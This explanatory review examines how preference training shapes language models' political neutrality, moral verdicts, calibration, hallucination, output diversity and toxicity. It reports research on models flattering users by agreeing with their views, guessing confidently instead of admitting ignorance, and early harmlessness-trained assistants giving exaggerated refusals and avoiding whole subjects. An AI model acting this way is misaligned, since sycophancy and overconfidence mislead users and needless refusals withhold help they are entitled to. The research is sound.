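The share of balanced answers is p before tuning and p′ after it. Each answer has a weight of exp(r/β), where r is its reward. The average weight is m₁ for balanced answers, m₀ for the rest and Z for all answers. Tuning makes balanced answers more common (p′ > p) exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

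If the starting model never gives a balanced answer, p is zero and tuning cannot produce one. The shift is small if the model already gives balanced answers almost every time. Because the weights are exponential, a few one-sided answers with very high rewards can outweigh many well-liked balanced ones. A higher average reward for balance therefore guarantees more balanced answers only when optimization is weak.

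Training can amplify raters' preferences even without reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the example above, the best of ten answers would be balanced 98 percent of the time. Meta selected answers this way for the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1, which could also have amplified raters' preferences.

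To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger sets of samples increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The same method could show whether reward models favour balanced answers on political questions.

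### One model before and after tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its tuned version, Instruct. Tam gave both models 84 unfinished sentences about contested issues, history, science and everyday matters.

| Opening | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Abortion access in America should be" | "a right, not a privilege" | Calls the topic "complex and sensitive" and sets out arguments for and against |
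| "Medicare for All would" | "be a disaster for the American people" | Describes the proposal |
| "Donald Trump's presidency was" | "a disaster for the environment" | Gives the dates and lists key aspects |
| "The Heritage Foundation promotes" | Lists its principles in the foundation's own voice | Identifies it as a conservative think tank and lists its positions |
| "The best way to cook a steak is" | Recommends searing it, then finishing it in the oven | Calls it "a matter of personal preference" and lists methods |

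The base model took positions from both political sides, opposing Medicare for All but also criticising Trump. Tam reports that the tuned model gave neutral text on all 84 prompts, but supports this with sample completions rather than a count of stances.

Tam also measured what happened inside the two models. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers at each of its layers. An earlier project had trained a simple classifier to tell Republicans from Democrats, using the tuned model's numbers for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The classifier defines a direction along which the two parties' tweets differ, and a text's position along that direction is its partisan score. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

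The base model's scores ran from −0.5, for a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union, to 1.253, for the one about the Heritage Foundation. The tuned model's scores ran from −0.011 to 0.388, so the range shrank from 1.753 to about 0.4. A range depends only on the two most extreme prompts, but the standard deviation also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07.

The tuned model's average score was 0.169, slightly on the Republican side, even though its text was balanced. Tam attributes about two thirds of that score to the average position of the congressional tweets used for the measurement. Much of the rest came from a formal style with numbered points, which was more common among Republicans in the tweets Tam inspected.

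Next, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into features people can sometimes interpret. Five features had recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or support for progressive legislation. All five were occasionally active in the base model but were at zero on every prompt in the tuned model.

However, the tuned model still contained the partisan structure. Tam altered both models' activations as they generated text. Pushing along the policy features changed the base model's politics but left the tuned model's text balanced. Yet in earlier experiments, pushing along the full partisan direction had reversed the tuned model's stance. Tam concludes that tuning disconnects partisan structure from the model's output without removing it.

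The evidence comes from one small model, which Meta tuned with supervised examples and DPO, not reinforcement learning. The classifier learned the partisan direction from the tuned model, so Tam cautions against reading the base model's scores as Republican or Democratic. Some of the narrowing may come from general differences in how the base and tuned models represent text.

The comparison also covers all of post-training. A base model can hardly continue "Abortion access in America should be" without stating a position, but supervised fine-tuning teaches a chat model to treat the words as a request for information. The tuned model even hedged about steak, so its caution was not limited to politics. Tam's results support the claim that the finished model takes fewer sides, but they cannot show that raters' comparisons are the cause.

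### Neutrality from written policy and example answers

A developer could also make a model neutral without relying on raters' tastes. It can write a policy for how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented as a first draft. It can then train the model on example answers that follow the policy. In that case, the neutrality would appear during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training starts.

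Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, looked for the stage of training at which a model's stances change. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and repeatedly tested them during the process with 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each free-form answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

The example answers used in training strongly affected how often the model took no side. WildChat contains conversations between real users and GPT-3.5, and 72.3 percent of its relevant answers were neutral. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67 percent of the relevant answers were supportive, raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of an answer supporting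 immigration by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and a related method, SimPO, using comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows how the probability of a neutral answer changed.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

They describe these changes as minimal, but a drop of 0.24 seems too large for that. More importantly for the argument, neutrality fell in all nine cases, when it should have risen.

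The likely reason is that the comparisons contained little information about taking sides. In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected answers usually had similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. UltraFeedback's ratings came from AI, so the table is not a direct test of human preferences. On HH-RLHF, where people made the choices, stances on abortion stayed largely stable.

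To test the effect of a clear preference, Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. PPO barely changed it in either direction, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A smaller penalty allowed more change. A consistent preference in the data is therefore not always amplified in practice, even if the ideal formula predicts that it will be. None of the pairs compared a balanced answer with a one-sided one, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if raters consistently preferred balance.

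Bhatia and colleagues make a strong case that example answers can produce neutrality on their own, but they do not rule out an indirect role for raters. The neutral answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, itself a tuned model, so they may reflect earlier ratings. Written policy can also work through raters, as it did when OpenAI told its reviewers to avoid taking positions. To separate the effect of policy from that of raters' own preferences, researchers would need to give similar raters different instructions and compare the resulting models.

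### Raters who reward agreement with the user

Raters might also reward answers that agree with the user. The model would then learn to take sides, giving liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative ones.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports early evidence for this from 15,000 comparisons in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The researchers used GPT-4 to label each pair of answers on 23 features, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimized answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of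 sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how much each answer in three datasets of human comparisons agreed with the user. They then subtracted the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed less from the percentage in which it agreed more.

| Dataset | Who made the comparisons | All claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims |
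|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +19.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +3.3 |

Across all claims, the effect is modest, and ties were the most common result in every dataset. The effect is larger for contested moral claims, which are the closest to political questions. But the scale runs from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing the user's claim, with neutral answers in the middle. A positive figure could mean that raters preferred agreement to neutrality, or that they preferred neutrality to a challenge, which would fit the argument that raters reward balance.

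The two explanations also apply to different prompts. Shapira and colleagues stress that sycophancy depends on the view the user expresses and is not a general tilt towards one side of a debate, so a reward model can favour agreement with people on both sides. If a question gives no hint of the user's politics, the model has no view to agree with.

The raters in the illustrative example can produce both kinds of behaviour. When a question reveals nothing about the user, they favour the balanced answer. If the user is clearly on the left and all the raters judge the answers as that user would, the left-leaning answer is worth 1 to them and the balanced one 0.8, so they choose the left-leaning answer 55 percent of the time. With β at 0.2, this small preference leads the tuned model to give that answer about 73 percent of the time. It would give a user on the right the right-leaning answer just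 as often.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may also reward agreement because they share the user's opinion. They expect this to be more common when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. Chatbot Arena works that way and has the highest figure for contested moral claims, though the datasets differ in many other ways. Researchers could distinguish a reward for balance from a reward for agreement by running the before-and-after comparison with and without a sentence that reveals the user's views.

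## Judgement on values and confidence about facts

Some also say that human feedback discourages bold judgement, which can mean committing to a moral or political verdict, stating a factual claim with confidence, or saying something unusual. An answer about the minimum wage could do any of these.

| Kind of judgement | Bold | Timid |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes, raise it." | "That depends on what you value." |
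| Factual claim | "Congress introduced it in 1938." | "I think it dates from the 1930s, but I'm not sure." |
| Unusual answer | "Let each town draw its rate by lot." | "Raise it gradually, in line with prices." |

A model that avoids taking positions on values can still guess at facts. In Timoneda's test, Claude Opus 4.8 rarely took a position on abortion except with strongly conservative users. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), a report from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a 50 percent "hallucination rate" for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model in the series. This means that when Opus 5.5 failed to answer a factual question correctly, half the time it had guessed instead of saying that it did not know.

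Certainty can also mean either how sure an answer sounds or how often the model gives the same answer when researchers repeat the question. A model that replies "probably yes" every time sounds unsure but is entirely consistent.

### Verdicts on moral dilemmas

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, measured the second kind of certainty. They gave 28 models 1,367 short moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687, one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. The other 680 were ambiguous, such as one in which a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

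The researchers put each scenario in six forms, using three wordings with the two actions in either order. They sampled several answers to each form and estimated the probability p of each action. Their measure of uncertainty was entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 if the model always picks the same action and 1 if it picks each of the two actions half the time. An 80/20 split gives about 0.7.

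Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But seven models usually had a clear preference even in the ambiguous scenarios, where they averaged about 0.7. One was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that also gave near-unanimous answers to opinion surveys. Four of the others (GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's text-bison-001) largely preferred the same actions. Any two of them correlated at 0.75 or higher, but none correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group, made up mostly of open models. All four refused to help the mother die and chose to continue a revolution against an oppressive regime, even though people would be imprisoned or killed.

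In a later summary, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, Shi and Scherrer (2024) suggest that training on human preferences may have instilled these verdicts. This is consistent with the fact that the open models in the second group had been fine-tuned only on collections of academic tasks. But the four models that agreed were also large and proprietary, and Google had not disclosed whether text-bison-001 was trained on human preferences. Preference training is not necessary for decisiveness, since one of the seven decisive models, Google's flan-t5-xl, had been fine-tuned only on academic tasks. All 28 models had been tuned in some way, so the study contains no before-and-after comparison.

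If the suggestion is right, preference training made models give bolder verdicts when forced to choose. When models declined to answer in that test, the researchers added an instruction not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* also pressed for answers, after giving dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet through their ordinary websites. The models occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences, but they made a choice when a standard follow-up asked for one.

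Small changes in a question's format can also produce what looks like a moral judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Scherrer and colleagues' use of six question forms gives some protection against this, but users might ask in many other ways.

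### The bias towards inaction and towards "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, report something closer to timidity. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems of cooperation. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing in the dilemmas, even when acting would have helped more people. This held whether or not the action broke a moral rule.

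The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The models were asked either whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on the call rather than help. A person who answers "no" to the first question should answer "yes" to the second, but the models tended to answer "no" to both. Both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum.

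The last experiment, which is the most relevant to training, compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat model showed strong biases towards inaction and "no". Centaur had also been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning in itself was not the cause. Maier told Dolan that aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour had caused the biases.

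That conclusion is sound for post-training as a whole but too narrow if it refers only to human ratings, because the experiment had no checkpoint that separated Meta's supervised fine-tuning from its DPO. The experiment also covered only one family of models.

The "no" bias is poor evidence of caution, because the verdict in a yes/no question changes together with the word that expresses it and that word's position among the options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these three factors by asking whether the model approved or opposed, by printing "yes" first or last, and by replacing the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. The study ran 1.35 million trials with 20 dilemmas and ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. It scored each bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias.

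Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had the largest apparent bias towards "no", at −0.91, of which the word "no" accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no measurable tendency to reject what the question proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased in ordinary yes/no questions, at −0.08. But when Huang balanced the words, labels and positions, it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whatever the question asked it to affirm. Several other new models had the same hidden tendency to a smaller degree.

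*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that an older generation of models favoured "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. A yes/no political questionnaire would measure this bias along with any political lean.

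Huang also found a better way to ask, in which models stated their decisions in free text and a separate model recorded which course they had chosen. Two families of judging models agreed on 99.3 percent of these records, and the decisions largely matched the models' numerical ratings of each course. Recent models can therefore give readable moral verdicts when asked for a decision. Choosing inaction is also a verdict, though a conservative one because it leaves things as they are.

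### Moral certainty in political role-play

Models' political verdicts also depend on how hard the questioner presses. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as unions, healthcare and surveillance. In four successive stages, the model reacted to a conflict, weighed competing loyalties, named its "non-negotiables" before a deadline, and explained what it had sacrificed. Three judge models scored how far the tested model committed to a stance, from 0 for none to 5 for a strong stance backed by action.

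Average commitment was 3.08 when the researchers asked about the issues directly and 4.47 across the stages of the role-play, with a peak of 4.75 in the third stage. The models' overall political scores barely changed, so the pressure mostly led them to state their existing positions more firmly.

The judges also scored ten traits out of 20. One was moral certainty, meaning confident and definitive moral judgement with little acknowledgement of ambiguity.

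| Model | Moral certainty (0–20) | Commitment (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.04 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.69 | 4.07 |
| Llama | 12.94 | 3.88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13.66 | 4.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.16 | 3.99 |
| Qwen3 235B, 2507 version | 14.45 | 4.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.71 | 4.39 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17.87 | 4.73 |

Khetan and Khetan describe Grok as tuned to be more assertive, so its score fits the idea that developers can choose how decisive a model is. But decisiveness also depends on the setting. A later version, Grok 4.3, usually took no position on abortion in Timoneda's conversations.

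The certainty scores have some problems. Claude and Grok were two of the three judges, although all three agreed closely. A model in a role-play may also be expressing its character's convictions. The benchmark also counts moral certainty as a conservative trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal one, which is a more serious problem for measuring political lean. A model would score as less liberal for arguing for open borders with complete conviction, and as more liberal for hedging everything.

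PoliticsBench cannot show the effect of tuning either. It presents one Qwen model as a base model for comparison, but the model's name matches a release that Alibaba had already tuned. The two Qwen models have the same commitment score.

The claim that tuned models give less bold verdicts holds when finished chat models answer freely, as in Tam's comparison of Llama before and after tuning, but not when they are pressed for a verdict. Tuned models then often commit firmly, and evidence from Scherrer and colleagues hints that preference training may have made some of them firmer.

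### Calibration before and after tuning

With factual questions, boldness can be checked against the truth. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

A calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence. A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies.

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration comes from GPT-4, now an old model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, taking the probability it gave to each option as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after.

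Pretraining has a built-in correction for overconfidence that training on reward lacks. Suppose a base model gives its top answers 70 percent probability, but they are right only 60 percent of the time. The model could predict text better by shifting some probability to other answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining usually makes improvements this easy.

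Preference training raises the odds of whichever answer scores higher. For each question in some set, a calibrated model might give one answer 70 percent of the time and an alternative 30 percent. If the more common answer gets 0.2 more reward only because it sounds more plausible, training with a β of 0.1 multiplies its odds by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The model then gives that answer about 95 percent of the time. It has learned nothing new about the subject, so that answer is still right on only 70 percent of these questions.

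Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. They sampled many answers to each question and used another model to group those with the same meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Among models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any format.

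The base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. According to the theory, a model is calibrated only if it can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing, and it often can't do that when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Current models do a lot of this reasoning, so some of their miscalibration may not come from preference training.

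### How expressed doubt loses reward

A model can also be overconfident in its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", and ones that weaken it, such as "I think". Models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, while the base and instruction-tuned versions used more weakeners. Including the instruction-tuned versions links the change to the RLHF stage more precisely than comparing only base and finished models would.

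The reward is the likely reason. A reward model gave text containing weakeners an average score of −1.86, a heavy penalty. The human raters whose choices are used to train such models disliked expressed uncertainty, but they did not favour strengtheners, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected.

Newer reward models have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of uncertainty to the start of answers. Every reward model tested gave significantly higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to wrong answers stated with doubt. The models' accuracy at picking out correct answers also fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer sounded uncertain. A correction to the reward greatly reduced the bias.

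Sparrow's reluctance to answer "I don't know" after reinforcement learning fits this pattern.

Raters can dislike doubt and still prefer balanced answers, because a balanced answer need not express any doubt. "Supporters say a higher minimum wage would help low-paid workers" is a confident factual statement about what supporters say. Raters can therefore reward a model for withholding its verdict on the minimum wage and also penalise it for admitting doubt about when the law was passed.

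### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, is a test of difficult factual questions in which a model may say that it does not know. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model did not get right on which it guessed instead of saying so. The figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from its October report on Gemini 4 Carbon.

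| Model | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and guessed on 11 percent of the rest, so it gave a wrong answer to about 5 percent of the whole test. Knowing the answer and declining to guess are also separate abilities. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon, but guessed more readily when it did not know.

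These figures also depend on the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that in October it dropped questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's rate fell to 4 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's moved only from 51 to 50. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was so much lower that it can hardly measure the same thing. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch post first put the model's hallucination rate at 4.2 percent and, a few hours later, at 2 percent.

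The differences between models should not be attributed to human feedback alone. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used preference training, yet their models' rates range from 4 to 59 percent. The test covers only finished models, which also differ in their pretraining data, reasoning and other rewards.

Automatic grading is another plausible cause. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, when it introduced the test, that nearly all evaluations encourage guessing because they give credit for right answers and take nothing off for wrong ones. Let p be the chance that a guess is right:

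- With one point for a right answer and no penalty, a guess earns p on average. This is always at least as good as the zero for "I don't know".
- If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. It pays only when p is above one half.

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards if "I don't know" and a wrong answer earn the same reward. A model could then learn to guess without any human ratings. Raters who can't tell a good guess from a bad one would also encourage guessing.

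The studies of calibration, wording and reward models all suggest that preference training tends to increase confidence in factual claims, often beyond what the model's knowledge justifies. The Gemini 4 models show that finished systems need not end up that way, but the idea that human feedback reduces boldness about facts is still mostly wrong.

### The loss of unusual answers

The third sense of boldness is about how much a model's answers vary. If a thousand people ask a model for an argument about the minimum wage, they might get a thousand different arguments or the same one with small changes.

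*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after RLHF on summarising text and following instructions, sampling several outputs for each prompt. RLHF helped the models cope with prompts unlike those in training but substantially reduced the variety of their outputs. Because the comparison starts from the supervised model, it isolates the effect of RLHF, which most of the evidence on verdicts does not do.

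Different companies' models also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected open-ended requests from real users and found that individual models repeated themselves and that different models gave similar answers. Asked for a metaphor about time, models from many developers mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Shared pretraining text and training on other models' outputs could both contribute to this, so the resemblance between companies is weaker evidence about human feedback than Kirk and colleagues' comparison.

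Raters may contribute by preferring text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked at pairs of answers that people had rated as equally correct. The answer that a base model considered more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They call this typicality bias, and the formula for preference training shows how it narrows the output. Suppose each answer y earns a bonus of α log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and α is the strength of the bias. Among answers of equal quality, tuning then gives

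π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, tuning squares the probabilities and rescales them. Three equally good answers that started at 60, 30 and 10 percent end up at about 78, 20 and 2. The rarest one loses most of its share although no rater thought it was worse.

Zhang and colleagues recovered a good part of the lost variety by asking the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. The model can evidently still produce unusual answers, but it seldom does without such a request.

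The claim holds in this sense, which also has the best evidence that preference training is responsible. Most of that evidence comes from summaries, creative writing and general requests, so it is uncertain how much preference training narrows political argument. But it could do so without any political motive. For example, a proposal to set the minimum wage by lottery could disappear from a model's answers simply because few people have written one.

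## Socially unacceptable language

Human feedback is also supposed to keep chat models from producing insults, slurs, threats, unwelcome sexual content and demeaning generalizations about groups of people. Researchers usually call such language toxic, and many measure it with Perspective API, an automatic tool that scores a text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

How rude an answer is and what view it expresses are separate matters, as three views on pay and poverty show.

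| View | Polite wording | Rude wording |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage should rise | "Low-paid workers need more to live on." | "Only a greedy parasite would oppose a rise." |
| The minimum wage should not rise | "A rise would cost some people their jobs." | "Only an idiot would want a rise." |
| Poor people are lazy | "People on low incomes tend to make less effort." | "The poor are lazy scum." |

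Training that penalized only rude wording would leave a model free to argue either side of the minimum wage debate. A demeaning generalization about poor people is harder to deal with, because it is demeaning even when worded politely. A rule against such generalizations is therefore partly a rule about which views a model may express.

Automatic tools often rely on particular words and miss the meaning. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, and found that all of them let through too much coded hate speech that names no group. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate.

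### How harmlessness ratings work

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected harmlessness ratings for an early assistant. A crowdworker tried to provoke the model, for instance into using toxic language or helping to plan a bank robbery. At each turn the model gave two replies, the crowdworker picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In training, the other reply counted as the better one.

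If a request for an insult gets one abusive reply and one refusal, the refusal receives the higher reward, so training makes refusals more common. With enough comparisons, the reward model can learn what abusive replies have in common and give low scores to insults that no rater saw.

Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. On a sample from the whole dataset, its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63 percent of the time.

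Because raters picked the worse reply, the data taught the model what to avoid but not how to respond well to an offensive request, and "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a high score. Early in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Training a model to avoid offensive language can evidently make it avoid whole subjects, which may look like political caution.

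### Toxicity and sentiment in the first tuned models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* tested toxicity by having models continue unfinished sentences from a public collection. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size. It had become better at following instructions about tone, whether they called for respect or bias, as one would expect from training with raters who put helpfulness first. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias.

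Unlike InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant was trained specifically to be harmless. Bai and colleagues asked it to finish sentences such as "The Atheist man was very", varying the race or religion, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier, which estimates how positive a text is. After tuning, the scores were higher for all groups. These models had no ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the result is better evidence about RLHF itself than InstructGPT's scores are.

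Its effect on bias between groups was hard to establish. If every group's score rises by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same. The classifier was also unreliable, giving a score near zero to a sentence about an atheist who questioned religious dogma and based his ethics on reason and observation. In a separate test of gender and occupation, the biases of the tuned models closely followed those of the untuned ones.

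### Toxicity, stereotypes and ethics by training stage

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured each stage separately. They fine-tuned four base models, with 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's project. They then applied PPO and DPO, each from the same supervised checkpoint.

| Test | Measure | Base model | After PPO or DPO |
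|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst Perspective score among five continuations of a provocative sentence | Varies by model | No clear change |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 biased statements that the model agreed with | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Ethics | Share of 983 wrong actions that the model failed to call wrong | 56.8% | 38.3% (PPO), 40.3% (DPO) |

Toxicity changed little overall because it rose slightly during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during preference training. Li and colleagues trace this to the data. Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 5.7 percent of the answers that raters preferred and 8.6 percent of those they rejected. During supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. Training on the raters' comparisons then reduced toxicity by about as much as fine-tuning had increased it.

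The other two results are weaker than they look. Both tests asked yes-or-no questions. "Yes" was the prejudiced answer in the stereotype test and always the correct answer in the ethics test, because every action listed was wrong. A model that had merely learned to say "yes" more often would seem both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li and colleagues suspect that the models agreed with stereotypes because training had taught them to agree with users. Most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes came from supervised fine-tuning.

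### Overt and covert bias

A model might stop saying demeaning things about a group and still keep the associations behind them. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, looked for such covert bias against African Americans in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model a tweet in African American English, or the same message in standard American English, followed by words such as "He is". They then compared how probable the model found various personality traits as the next word. The association score of a trait t is

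q(t) = average of log [P(t | African American English) / P(t | standard English)]

A positive score means the model links the trait more closely with African American English. To measure overt bias, the researchers named the racial group, such as "Black" or "White", and left out the dialect.

Before tuning, the model linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. An unbiased model would score close to zero on every trait. Barnhart and colleagues tuned the model on HH-RLHF with DPO and two related methods, none of which changed these covert associations much. Longer training and other preference datasets made little difference either, though overt associations were easier to change.

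The overt associations moved much less when supervised fine-tuning came before DPO. Applied directly to the base model, DPO lowered the average overt score for traits by 0.365, making the typical trait about 31 percent less probable for Black people relative to White people. After supervised fine-tuning, DPO lowered the score by only 0.032, or about 3 percent. The averages include both good and bad traits, so they measure how far the associations moved, not whether they improved. The overt scores are also noisy because English has few names for racial groups.

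Meta's own tuned version, Llama 3 Instruct, came closest to an even pattern of covert associations, but it linked nearly all the traits with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that current methods remove some biases only by introducing others. However, they tuned only two small models and updated only a small set of added parameters, so more extensive training might work better.

### Hostility to out-groups

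In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) used prompts that named no group. They collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each of 77 models, and a classifier marked each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For the 56 models that could simply continue the two words, most of them base models, the odds of a negative sentence were 115 percent higher after "They are" than after "We are". In human-written web text of the kind developers use for pretraining, the odds were 70 percent higher.

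Preference-tuned models such as Llama 2 Chat produced less hostile sentences about "them" and less flattering ones about "us" than their base versions did. But the tuned models got a different prompt, which included a random sentence from the web as context because their output was otherwise repetitive, and this could account for some of the difference. Among the few models that gave usable output with both prompts, the longer prompt reduced both biases in one model but increased both in Google's text-bison. The 77 models include supervised and DPO versions of Tulu 2, and comparing those two under one prompt would isolate the effect of preference training.

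Training text can change this hostility without any ratings. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned several base and instruction-tuned models on tweets by American partisans. Before fine-tuning, the odds of a negative sentence were 83 percent higher for "They are" than for "We are". After fine-tuning, they were 550 percent higher. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the tweets after removing positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them". The resulting model was about as biased as GPT-2 before fine-tuning, or less.

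### The argument that politeness norms are political

If people of all parties drew the line between acceptable and offensive speech in the same place, training a model to respect it would have no political effect. The argument that such training favours liberals makes three claims:

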